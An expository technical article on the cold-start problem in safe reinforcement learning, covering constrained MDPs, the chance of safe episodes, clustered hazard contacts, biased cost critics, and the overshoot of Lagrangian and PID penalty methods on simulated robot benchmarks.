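# The cold-start problem in safe reinforcement learning

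## Safety constraints in reinforcement learning and what a cold start is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring more reward. The agent learns that an action is bad mostly by trying it. This is harmless in a board game, but a machine that moves among people can do damage while it learns, and can keep doing damage afterwards if its reward took no account of harm. Safe reinforcement learning addresses both problems. The cold-start problem arises at the beginning of training, when an agent with random settings breaks its safety rule in nearly every attempt and so has hardly any safe behaviour to learn from.

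### A robot, a goal and some hazards

OpenAI's Safety Gym is a suite of simulated environments with tasks such as moving a small wheeled robot across a flat floor to a goal without touching the hazards around it. The experiments in *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) used almost the same layout, with one goal and several hazards in random places. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning in a Simulated Robotic Arm* (2023), the suite has three types of robot (a point, a car and a quadruped), which can reach goals, press buttons or push objects.

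At each time step the robot is in a state $s$, which covers its position, speed and sensor readings, and it takes an action $a$, here a command to the wheels. The policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It is usually a neural network, and training changes its parameters. An episode is one run from start to finish, here 1,000 steps. The robot earns reward $r$ for getting closer to the goal. A separate signal, the cost $c$, is 1 for each step in which the robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise.

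Two numbers then sum up a policy:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t)\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t)\Big].$$

$J_r$ is the return, the total reward the policy earns on average, and $J_c$ is its expected cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. The numerical examples below omit discounting, so an episode's cost is the number of steps the robot spent on hazards.

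A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) treats reward and cost separately. The goal is to maximise the return $J_r(\pi)$ subject to $J_c(\pi) \le d$, where $J_c(\pi)$ is the policy's expected cost and $d$ is the cost limit. If the designer instead trained on reward minus cost, they would have to decide how many metres of progress are worth one collision. A policy is feasible if its expected cost is within the limit and infeasible otherwise. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the set of feasible policies as $\{\pi : J_c(\pi) \le d\}$.

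The literature also uses "feasible" in other senses. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) calls a policy feasible if it stays safe forever from at least one state. Under this definition, a robot that circles safely in one corner but crashes from everywhere else has a feasible policy, even though its average cost could be very high. In *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) criticize work on safe reinforcement learning for using the vocabulary of feasibility inconsistently. They define feasibility for states as well as policies, because a state that is harmless now can make later harm unavoidable, as when a car is going too fast to stop before an obstacle. $J_c$ accounts for delayed harm differently, by adding up cost over the whole episode.

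### What "safe" can require

The CMDP does not specify how strict the limit should be, or whether every policy during training must satisfy it or only the final one, so two people who both ask for a safe robot may want quite different things.

Safety constraints usually require the expected cost to stay below some positive limit $d$. On Safety Gym and the later Safety Gymnasium, the limit is usually 25, which in the running example lets the robot spend up to 25 of its 1,000 steps on hazards, on average. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, accept this kind of limit for soft constraints such as wear or energy use, where some cost is tolerable if it stays low. But *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a limit on the average doesn't guarantee that every trajectory has a cost of at most $d$. Five invented policies, each with 100 representative episodes, show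 how widely the costs of individual trajectories can vary under such a limit.

| Policy | Cost of its 100 episodes | Average cost | Within a limit of 25? | Safe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 cost 0, 10 cost 200 | 20 | yes | 90 |
| B | all cost 20 | 20 | yes | 0 |
| C | all cost 0 | 0 | yes | 100 |
| D | 60 cost 0, 40 cost 200 | 80 | no | 60 |
| E | all cost between 60 and 100 | 80 | no | 0 |

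Policies A and B are both feasible at a cost limit of 25, but neither would satisfy someone who wanted the robot to avoid the hazards. Policy A avoids them in nine episodes out of ten and spends a fifth of the remaining episode on top of one, while Policy B clips one in every episode. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object to expected cost because it treats rare severe events the same as frequent mild ones. They propose an additional measure based on the number of consecutive unsafe steps.

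A stricter requirement is zero cost in every episode, which only policy C in the table meets. Wagner and colleagues require that the probability of the robot ever entering a state with positive cost be zero. Because costs are never negative, the average cost can be zero only if the probability of a violation is zero, so a CMDP can express this requirement by setting $d = 0$. They argue that a positive limit makes no sense where any violation is a catastrophe, and that it confuses what the task requires with a setting that engineers tune. This argument is hard to dispute for collisions with people but weak for battery use.

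A limit of zero is hard to verify and makes training harder. Expected cost can only be estimated from a finite number of episodes, and a policy that touches a hazard in 1% of its episodes has about an 82% chance ($0.99^{20}$) of touching none in 20 test runs. The experiments in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) used a limit of 0 instead of the usual 25. The standard methods that penalize cost did much worse, and their training was too unstable to reach a reasonable reward.

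Neither requirement so far concerns the learning process itself. Training produces a sequence of policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_{\text{last}}$, and each must act in the environment to gather data for the next. *SHAPO* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which the constraint applies only to $\pi_{\text{last}}$, while the harm done during training grows with the sum of $J_c(\pi_i)$ over all the policies. Someone who trains a robot in a real building will want no violations during training, or at least a bound on that sum. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* sets a strict requirement that every policy chosen for execution satisfy $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$. With $d = 0$, this forbids even one contact from the first episode on.

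Weaker guarantees for the training period are common. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (2026), for example, bounds the total violation over many episodes, which does not imply that each episode is safe. In a "soft" total, good episodes can offset bad ones, so a policy 10 over the limit followed by one 10 under it gives a total violation of zero. A "hard" total counts only the amounts over the limit.

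A safe final policy and safe training are therefore separate aims, and a method can achieve either without the other. A robot may crash ten thousand times in a simulator and still end up with a safe policy. Another may average 24 contacts from its first day to its last, always within a limit of 25, and never learn to avoid hazards. Wagner and colleagues explicitly aim for a safe final policy and assume that training takes place in simulation or another setting where damage is contained. Safety from the first episode requires outside help, because a learner with no information about its environment cannot identify which policies are safe, so *DOPE* (2021) assumes that the algorithm receives a safe baseline policy before it starts.

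### How a policy improves

Most algorithms in this field are policy-gradient methods. They run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate, for each recorded action, whether it led to more reward than the policy usually gets from that state. They then adjust the network's parameters to make the better actions more probable and the worse ones less probable, discard the batch, and collect another.

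The measure of "better than usual" is the advantage function,

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the total the policy can expect from state $s$ onwards, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total it can expect if it first takes action $a$ and then carries on as normal. Safe reinforcement learning usually needs two of these. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a reward critic and a cost critic, two learned estimators of future reward and future cost, and notes that the signs work in opposite directions: an update should favour actions with a high reward advantage and actions with a low cost advantage.

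Suppose the robot is heading for a hazard. It swerves half the time, and can then expect 4 more steps of contact in the rest of the episode. Otherwise it drives on and can expect 16. Its expected cost from this state is therefore 10, so swerving has a cost advantage of −6 and driving on has one of +6. An update that looks only at cost makes swerving more likely. If the goal lies just behind the hazard, though, the reward advantages will favour driving on. Any method for the CMDP has to resolve this conflict thousands of times.

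Each update can change the policy only so much, because the algorithm has to predict how a new policy $\pi$ would perform from a batch collected under the old policy $\pi_k$. The standard method weights each recorded action by the ratio $\pi(a \mid s)/\pi_k(a \mid s)$, so that an action the new policy would take twice as often counts double. This corrects for the choice of actions but not for the states the robot visits. If the new policy takes the robot to a part of the floor that the batch hardly covers, the prediction fails.

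Trust-region methods deal with this by limiting how much each update can change the policy. They accept only policies whose average KL divergence from $\pi_k$, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is at most some small number $\delta$. These policies make up the trust region. With $\delta = 0.01$, a robot that swerves with probability 50% in every state could raise that to only about 57% in one update, so becoming safe takes many updates.

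Put together, these pieces give the update that a large family of methods shares. In the form given by *CSPO* (2026), the next policy maximises the expected reward advantage subject to

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d,$$

which in words is the present cost plus the change in cost, no greater than the limit. For a policy already near the limit this is a mild restriction. For policy E in the table, with an average cost of 80 against a limit of 25, the change would have to be −55 in one go, and the trust region may contain no policy that achieves it. The update then has no solution, and the algorithm needs some other rule.

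### When a start is cold

A cold start is training from an initial policy whose expected cost is far above the limit and which produces few or no safe episodes. Policies D and E both have an average cost of 80, which makes them infeasible at a limit of 25. But 60 of policy D's episodes are safe, and a learner can compare them with the other 40 to find out what went right. Policy E has no safe episodes, so training from it is a cold start, while training from policy D is not. Whether training is a cold start also depends on the limit. Policy B is feasible at a limit of 25, but at a limit of zero it is infeasible and has never had a safe episode.

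Random initial parameters are the usual cause of a cold start. Yang and colleagues observe that they lead to unpredictable and often unsafe actions, and that the region of states from which the policy can stay safe typically starts small and grows with training. In their emergency-braking example, a policy trained for 50 steps still violated the constraint, but after 10,000 steps the trajectory stayed within it. If there are few hazards and the robot barely moves, an untrained policy may be safe but useless for the task.

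Even when safe episodes are scarce, the learner gets some information from the cost advantages, which reflect that an episode with 60 contacts is better than one with 100. The signal would vanish only if the cost recorded just success or failure and every episode failed, because then no action would look better than any other. *Zero Collapse* (2026) documents the equivalent problem for reward. When most of the initial policy's actions fell in a region of zero reward, REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, could get no learning signal and might never reach the actions worth learning from. A graded cost does give the learner a direction to follow, but that direction may lead the robot away from the hazards without bringing it nearer to the goal.

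"Cold start" describes this regime but is not an established name for it. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning tend to mention the situation in passing and use different terms. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "initial unsafety" and compares how fast different algorithms recover from it. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) distinguishes training "from scratch", which begins with a random policy and random value estimates, from a "warm start", which begins with a policy learned on existing data. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) uses "primacy bias" for a problem that can follow a bad start, in which heavy penalties early in training leave the agent too cautious later. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) comes closest in wording. It describes "cold-start" exploration as a safety risk because harmful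 outputs may appear before the policy has converged, but it is about choosing prompts for a language model.

In other work on language models, such as Li, Chen and colleagues' survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) and *RePolicy* (2026), "cold-start training" means supervised fine-tuning on worked examples before reinforcement learning begins. The term there refers to a remedy for a poor initial policy rather than the problem itself. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) use "cold-start safety gap" for a problem in models that have finished training. They report that seven tool-using models were 9 to 52 percentage points less safe at the start of a session than after 20 ordinary tasks.

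## Why an untrained policy almost never finishes an episode safely

An episode is safe only if every one of its steps is safe, so a small chance of violation per step becomes a large one over a long episode. Suppose an untrained robot touches a hazard with probability $p$ at each step, whatever happened at the steps before. The chance that it gets through all $T$ steps without a contact is

$$P(\text{safe episode}) = (1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

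Each costly step adds 1, so the average total cost of an episode is $pT$. The ten Safety Gymnasium tasks in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) have the same episode length, cost limit and 0-or-1 cost as the running example.

With $T = 1{,}000$ and $p = 0.01$, the average cost is 10, well within the limit, but the chance of a safe episode is only about one in 23,000. If the robot's $p$ were ten times lower, at 0.001, it would finish 37% of its episodes safely. To finish half of them safely, it would need $p$ below 0.0007.

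### Contacts come in clusters

Treating each step as independent is a poor approximation for a robot moving across a floor. A robot that is on a hazard now will probably still be on it at the next step, and a robot in open space cannot reach a hazard in one step. It therefore makes more sense to count visits to hazards than steps spent on them.

Suppose the robot averages 60 costly steps per episode, in three visits of 20 steps each. If visits begin independently and at a steady rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of no visits is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%. More generally, with average cost $J_c$ and visits of $L$ steps, the chance of a safe episode is about $e^{-J_c/L}$.

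| Average cost | Safe episodes if steps are independent | Safe episodes if visits last 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 95% |
| 10 | 1 in 23,000 | 61% |
| 25 | 1 in 100 billion | 29% |
| 60 | about 1 in 10²⁷ | 5% |

Differences between episodes further raise the share of safe episodes. If half of the random layouts put no hazard in the robot's way and the other half lead to six visits on average, the overall average is still three visits, but slightly more than half of the episodes are safe.

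Wagner and colleagues published average costs alongside the share of safe episodes, so we can check both models against their results. These results come from the hardest level of the navigation tasks, after 20 million steps of training with a cost limit of zero. The table below shows results for four existing algorithms. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, give the share of safe episodes that independence would imply and the visit length $L$ that would reconcile the average cost with the observed share.

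| Algorithm and task | Average cost | Safe episodes | Implied by independence | Implied visit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP, point robot to goal | 110 | 15% | about 10⁻⁵⁰ | 58 steps |
| FOCOPS, point robot to goal | 88 | 34% | about 10⁻⁴⁰ | 82 steps |
| PPO-Lagrangian, car to goal | 54 | 45% | about 10⁻²⁴ | 68 steps |
| CPO, point robot to goal | 9.3 | 86% | 0.009% | 62 steps |

The independence assumption is off by dozens of orders of magnitude in three of the four rows. The implied visit lengths are probably too long, though, because each row averages five training runs. Averaging a careful policy with a reckless one would make contacts look clustered even if they were not clustered within each run. All four policies had also finished training, and an untrained robot may stay on hazards for longer or shorter than they do.

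*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) avoids the problem of mixed runs by following a single trained policy per task through 40 episodes. In the four highest-cost navigation episodes, cost kept accumulating over much of the episode. The robot either stayed on hazards for a long time or kept returning to them. Either behavior would concentrate cost in a few episodes and leave more of the others without any cost.

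### Measuring the longest violation

A metric from Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, measures clustering directly. Their expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) starts from the longest unbroken run of costly steps in each episode, $d_\tau^{\max}$, and divides it by the episode's length $l_\tau$. The largest value in a batch $D$ of episodes represents that batch, and EMCC is the average over batches:

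$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\Big].$$

In their example, two paths around a forbidden circular zone have similar total costs, but the longest run of consecutive steps inside the zone is 8 on one path and 3 on the other. In their experiments, they calculate EMCC separately for each third of training and keep only the worst 10% of batches.

On the point robot's goal task, TRPO-Lagrangian, a method that penalises cost, violated the constraint on about 5% of all training steps. Its EMCC in the first third of training was 0.34, so in the worst batches the robot spent about a third of an episode continuously on hazards. If violations were independent at the 5% rate, the longest run in a batch of ten episodes would be only three or four steps. Contacts therefore cluster early in training too, though the first third covers more than three million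 steps and most of the policies in it had already had some training.

Comparing algorithms by EMCC requires some care because the number of episodes per batch differed in these experiments. Methods that discard their data after each update collected ten or twenty episodes per batch, while methods that reuse old data collected one. The maximum over ten episodes tends to be higher than the maximum over one, even if the robots behave identically.

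Clustering also affects how much the learner can learn from each unsafe step. Eckel and colleagues argue that short violations near the edge of a forbidden zone are more informative than long ones deep inside it, because they help the learner locate the boundary. If the robot's sixty unsafe steps occur in three visits, the learner sees it drive onto a hazard only three times, compared with sixty times if each step is a separate contact. The clustered policy therefore has more safe episodes but provides fewer examples of the mistake it needs to correct.

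### How costly untrained policies are

We cannot tell from the arithmetic whether a real untrained robot averages 60 costly steps or 6. Benchmark tables do not answer this directly because they list costs at the end of training. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, with eight algorithms that take cost into account. Trained with PPO, the point robot averaged 48 costly steps on the easier goal task and 159 on the harder one, and a car that had to press buttons averaged 399. These robots had learned to drive straight for the target through anything in the way. An untrained robot covers less ground, so its cost could be much lower.

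Failed training runs are a closer substitute for an untrained policy, since a policy that still earns almost no return has learned little about the task. On the harder goal task with a racing car, four of the eight cost-aware algorithms tested by Ji and colleagues finished with a return below 0.2, compared with 9.6 for PPO. Their average costs ranged from about 30 to 93, all above the limit of 25, which suggests that a car can spend a lot of time on hazards even when it makes no progress towards the goal. One of the algorithms that Eckel and colleagues tested on the point robot finished with a negative return and an average cost of 42. These figures make a cold start plausible for wheeled robots on a crowded floor, although training had changed all of these policies and some may have been worse than random.

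The quadruped in the same benchmark gives the opposite result. On the harder goal task, seven of the eight cost-aware algorithms finished with a return below 0.1 and a cost of zero, while PPO reached a return of 42 at a cost of 123. A robot that cannot walk does not reach the hazards, so its initial policy may well be safe, unless it only learned to stand still during training. Standing still does not protect the robot in the button tasks, where some obstacles move.

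Speed-limit tasks are the clearest exception. The robot earns reward for running, and Ji and colleagues define the cost as 1 at every step where its speed exceeds a threshold. A robot that applies random forces to its joints mostly twitches on the spot, so it probably starts within the limit and exceeds it only after learning to run.

The published results fit this expectation but do not prove it. Robots trained with algorithms that ignore cost break the speed limit most of the time. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library with its own benchmark, reports average costs between 448 and 960 for such algorithms on four speed-limit tasks. So cost in these tasks comes from the robot becoming competent. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method, MICE, had no constraint violations at any point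 in training on speed-limit tasks. The cost limit was 25, so this means that average cost stayed below 25, though individual episodes could still incur some cost. This would be very hard to achieve if the initial policy were far above the limit, so it is indirect evidence that these tasks do not have a cold start.

Eckel and colleagues found EMCC values between 0.61 and 0.85 in the first third of training for the hopper, a one-legged robot with a speed limit. In the worst batches, then, the robot exceeded the limit for most of an episode. These values don't make the hopper a counterexample, because a third of training is long enough for it to learn to hop fast, and EMCC measures only the worst batches.

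The hopper also shows how episode length can make average cost misleading. Its episodes can end early, which leaves fewer steps on which to incur cost. In the first third of training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower average cost than another algorithm, SAC-LB, but its episodes were much shorter and its EMCC was higher (0.85 against 0.76). In the formula at the start of this section, a shorter episode means a smaller $T$. With $p = 0.01$, an episode of 50 steps is safe 61% of the time, even if the robot is not careful. Methods that deliberately stop an episode create a similar artefact. *OmniSafe* notes that some of its average costs are exactly 25.00 because the algorithm ends an episode once the violation exceeds a set amount.

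An untrained policy almost never finishes an episode safely if the robot can move from the first step and the episode lasts a thousand steps on a crowded floor. This does not hold for robots that have to learn to walk before they can do any harm.

### Learning from a batch with no safe episodes

A learner that collects few episodes between updates may see no safe ones. The standard batch in Ji and colleagues' single-agent experiments is 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes. If a fraction $q$ of episodes is safe, the chance that a batch contains at least one safe episode is $1-(1-q)^{20}$. This chance is 64% at the clustered robot's 5% rate and 0.09% at the rate of 0.000043. At the lower rate, a training run of ten million steps would contain fewer than one safe episode on average if the policy never improved.

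The damage this does depends on what the environment records. Suppose it gives only one label per episode, $y_i = 1$ if episode $i$ was safe and 0 if it was not. A basic policy-gradient method then estimates the direction of improvement from $N$ episodes as

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (y_i - \bar y)\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $\bar y$ is the average label in the batch. If all 20 episodes are unsafe, every $y_i - \bar y$ is zero and so is the estimate. The policy does not change, and the next batch will probably look the same.

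If one of the 20 episodes is safe, the update has a signal again, but a crude one. Each of the safe episode's 1,000 actions gets a weight of 0.95, and each action in the other 19 episodes gets −0.05, so the update makes everything the robot did in the safe episode more likely, including the many actions that had nothing to do with hazards. The episode may also have been safe for an unhelpful reason, such as a lucky layout or because the robot spun in a corner. This is a particular risk for methods that imitate safe episodes.

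A cost at every step removes most of this difficulty. For example, the robot might approach a hazard at step 300 in two episodes, spending 20 steps in contact with it in one and passing to the side in the other. Both episodes contain other violations, so both are labeled "unsafe", but the costs after step 300 can distinguish them. Discounting helps to isolate the effect of the action. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a contact 100 steps later is weighted by 0.37 and one 300 steps later by only 0.05, so violations late in the episode have little effect on the comparison.

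A batch of 20 episodes from policy E in the previous section contains no safe episodes, but it does contain about 1,600 costly steps, and each provides evidence about the actions that led to it. The usual algorithms for constrained problems use this per-step information, which is why they can make progress from a cold start.

Estimates of average cost may still be noisy, especially when costly steps are clustered, even though clustering makes safe episodes far more common. With 60 independent costly steps per episode on average, the standard deviation of an episode's cost is about 7.5, and the average over 20 episodes has a standard error of 1.7. If the costly steps instead come in 20-step visits, with a Poisson number of visits per episode, the standard deviation is about 35 and the standard error over 20 episodes is 7.7. A drop of ten costly steps between two batches could then easily be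 due to chance rather than an improvement in the policy.

Wagner and colleagues suggest that gradient noise from finite samples is one reason no method they tested reached near-perfect safety on the harder navigation tasks. They also blame sparse cost signals, but those are mainly a problem late in training, because an untrained policy produces plenty of bad examples. A policy that violates its constraint in only 1% of episodes gives the learner one bad example in every five batches.

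### Underestimated costs

Per-step costs help only if the learner estimates future cost correctly. Gao and colleagues argue that the cost critic tends to underestimate it, and that this error is a key cause of the constraint violations that persist during training.

The mechanism is a form of selection. Suppose two actions both have a true expected cost of 10, and the critic's estimate of each is off by 4, upwards or downwards with equal probability. Each estimate is right on average. But a learner that wants low cost will choose the smaller one, which is 6 in three cases out of four and 14 in the fourth, so the action it chooses has an average estimate of 8. In symbols, with $\epsilon$ for the error,

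$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{a}\,(Q_c(s,a)+\epsilon_a)\big] \le \min_{a} Q_c(s,a).$$

Policy-gradient methods shift probability towards actions with low estimated cost, although they do not explicitly take the minimum. Some of these estimates are low only by mistake.

To test this, Gao and colleagues compared the critic's predictions with the average discounted cost of 1,000 episodes under the current policy. They tested two established algorithms, the trust-region method CPO and the penalty method PID Lagrangian. Both critics consistently underestimated cost by a significant margin in several environments.

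To reduce bias in the critic's cost estimates, MICE keeps a memory of unsafe states from the previous policy and adds an artificial cost whenever the robot comes close to one of them. The cost is larger the closer the current state is to its ten nearest neighbours in the memory, and it shrinks when the critic begins to overestimate. In experiments, the bias approached zero, and violations fell with little or no loss of return. Replacing the artificial cost with a constant, a plainer form of pessimism, did not have the same effect. Return fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

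None of this evidence isolates the first few updates, so its relevance to a cold start is partly inferred. The selection effect is strongest while an algorithm tries to reduce cost with a noisy critic, and an algorithm that starts far above its limit does this from early on. Before the first update, however, the policy has not yet selected any actions based on the critic's errors. An untrained critic can still give far too low an estimate of the cost, because new networks typically output values near zero. If a robot is on a hazard for 8% of its steps, for example, the true discounted cost with $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 8.

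This simpler kind of error does limited harm if it is the same in every state, because it largely cancels out of the cost advantage. Uneven errors matter more, such as when a critic is accurate in open space but underestimates cost near hazards. MICE is meant to correct these uneven errors.

The theoretical guarantees for MICE do not cover a cold start either. Its bound on the worst possible violation assumes that each update finds a policy that satisfies the estimated constraint, but when the current policy is far above the limit, the trust region may contain no such policy. Its proof of convergence requires a finite problem and infinitely many visits to every state-action pair. Underestimation can help explain why a robot keeps returning to hazards after thousands of updates, but an untrained robot enters them because it moves at random.

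## Penalty methods that weigh return and cost from the first update

The most common way to train under a cost limit is to add a cost penalty to the objective. The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every step the robot spends on a hazard, so the designer has to guess how much progress should offset each of those steps. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a wrong guess can leave the policy unsafe or stop the robot from learning anything. They add that a fixed penalty does nothing to keep cost within the limit during training, even if the final policy avoids the hazards.

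Lagrangian methods adjust the penalty as training goes on. They look for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the weight on cost. After each batch the algorithm estimates $J_c$ and updates the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big),$$

with a learning rate $\eta$. The weight rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes $\lambda$ as a learned price of violation. The policy update then uses the combined advantage $A_r - \lambda A_c$ in place of the reward advantage. For the robot heading towards a hazard, swerving had a cost advantage of −6. If it also has a reward advantage of −9, the combined advantage is −9 at $\lambda = 0$, zero at $\lambda = 1.5$ and +3 at $\lambda = 2$, so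 only a weight above 1.5 makes the robot swerve more often.

The standard examples are TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian. TRPO limits each update with a trust region. PPO does something similar by clipping the probability ratio, usually to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that changing an action's probability further doesn't improve the objective. Ray and colleagues tested both methods on 18 Safety Gym environments with three random seeds each, and scaled the results so that plain PPO scores 1. By the end of training, PPO-Lagrangian had reduced the excess over the cost limit to 0.03 and TRPO-Lagrangian to 0.02, but their returns were only 0.24 and 0.33, respectively. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because PPO gets part of its return by driving over hazards. Over all of training, both methods incurred about a quarter of PPO's cost, so most of their harm came before the final policy.

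### A cold start with no penalty

Suppose training begins with $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 0.01$, and the untrained robot has an average cost of 60 against a limit of 25. The first update raises $\lambda$ by $0.01 \times 35 = 0.35$. If removing one unit of cost loses two units of return, the penalty changes the direction of learning only once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. If cost stays at 60, $\lambda$ is 1.75 after five updates and 2.10 after six.

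Until then, the algorithm trains the robot to accept contacts in exchange for progress. It makes actions that take the robot straight toward the goal more likely, and later updates have to reverse this within the same limits on how far each update can change the policy.

Six updates are only about 1% of a typical run of ten million steps in batches of 20,000. That delay hardly matters to someone who trains in a simulator and cares only about the final policy. But with $\eta = 0.0001$, $\lambda$ would need 572 updates to pass 2, and the run has only 500. The delay depends just as much on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, one unit of cost is worth twenty units of return, and the delay at the original $\eta$ grows from six updates to 58.

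A higher starting value avoids the delay, but according to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to its software, a large initial $\lambda$ or learning rate can lead to low reward, while small values can lead to violations. The right starting value is the exchange rate between return and cost, which the designer doesn't know in advance.

### Overshoot

The multiplier also reacts late when cost falls. In a toy model of the whole cycle, each policy update changes average cost by $5 \times (2 - \lambda)$, so cost rises while $\lambda$ is below 2 and falls while it is above 2. Average cost cannot go below zero. Starting from the same values as before and updating $\lambda$ just before the policy gives the following results.

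| Update | λ | Average cost after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 79 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 57 |
| 11 | 4.4 | 23 |
| 14 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 22 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 29 | 0.9 | 28 |
| 36 | 2.0 | 50 |

Cost first climbs to 79 because the robot is learning to ignore hazards. When cost drops below the limit of 25 at update 11, $\lambda$ is 4.4, more than twice what the trade-off of two units of return per unit of cost requires. The policy therefore keeps giving up return until cost reaches zero, where it stays for nine updates. During those updates, return is 50 units lower than the limit would allow. By the time cost begins to rise again, $\lambda$ is too low to hold it at 25, and the robot breaks the limit a second time.

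The weight $\lambda$ falls slowly because cost cannot be negative, which limits each decrease to $\eta d$, here 0.25. Increases have no comparable cap, so a very bad start builds up a weight that takes many safe updates to remove.

Real training does not follow this model exactly, but Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found overshoot or oscillation in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They explain it with an equation for the policy parameters $x$ as they move under a Lagrangian method with constraint $g(x) = 0$:

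$$\ddot x + A\,\dot x + \alpha\, g(x)\,\nabla g(x) = 0.$$

This equation has the same form as the equation for a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the parameters back towards the constraint, and $\alpha$ is the learning rate of the multiplier. The matrix $A$, which comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint, acts as friction. If $A$ is positive definite, it slows movement in every direction and the swings die out. The toy model has no curvature because its exchange rate is constant. Its second peak is lower than its first only because cost cannot fall below zero.

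### A limit of zero

When $d = 0$, the update becomes $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \eta J_c$. Because $J_c$ is never negative, $\lambda$ can never fall. In the toy model with a limit of zero, $\lambda$ reaches 5.2 by the time cost falls to zero at update 10, and it stays there while cost remains zero. If the robot later has a 20-step contact in one of every hundred episodes, its average cost is 0.2 and $\lambda$ rises by 0.002 per update.

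If one unit of cost is worth two units of return, any $\lambda$ above 2 favours the same zero-cost policy, but too high a weight interferes with learning. With $\lambda = 5.2$, the reward gradient gets about 16% of the total weight and the noisy cost gradient gets the rest. This ratio depends on how unsafe the robot was in its first few updates, so a worse start leaves it permanently more cautious.

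A zero limit also violates a common assumption of Lagrangian analyses, including the one in *CSPO*, that some policy has a cost strictly below the limit. At $d = 0$ no such policy exists, because the cost can't be negative.

### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues treat the multiplier as a controller, like a thermostat that has to hold cost at the limit. The standard update sets $\lambda$ from the accumulated sum of past violations, which engineers call integral control. When such a controller is badly tuned, its output swings a quarter of a cycle behind the quantity it controls. Stooke and colleagues observed this pattern in their training curves. They add two terms to make a PID controller (proportional, integral and derivative). With $\Delta = J_c - d$, each iteration computes

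$$I \leftarrow \max(0, I + \Delta), \qquad \lambda = \max\big(0,\; K_P \Delta + K_I I + K_D \max(0, J_c - J_c^{\text{prev}})\big).$$

The proportional term responds to the current violation and disappears as soon as cost returns to the limit. The derivative term responds to rising cost and can act before the policy crosses the limit. It does not respond to falling cost, so it never slows a recovery. Setting $K_P = K_D = 0$ gives the standard method.

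In the cold-start example, a proportional gain of $K_P = 0.05$ contributes $0.05 \times 35 = 1.75$ to the first update, which brings $\lambda$ to 2.1, so the robot never learns to ignore hazards. In the toy model, cost falls steadily from 60, drops below the limit at update 12 and bottoms out at about 22. It gets below the limit no sooner than under the standard update, but the excess cost summed over the updates until then is 228 instead of 440.

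At a limit of zero, the proportional term lets $\lambda$ fall as cost falls, though never below $K_I I$, which still only grows.

Stooke and colleagues also divide the policy gradient by $1 + \lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause destructively large steps. To account for the scale of the rewards, they multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the reward gradient's length to its own, so that the two have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$. When they scaled the rewards of one navigation task by 0.1 and by 10, the learning curves were nearly identical with this correction and differed dramatically without it. The correction also makes 1 a natural starting value for $\lambda$, although they started from zero in their own runs.

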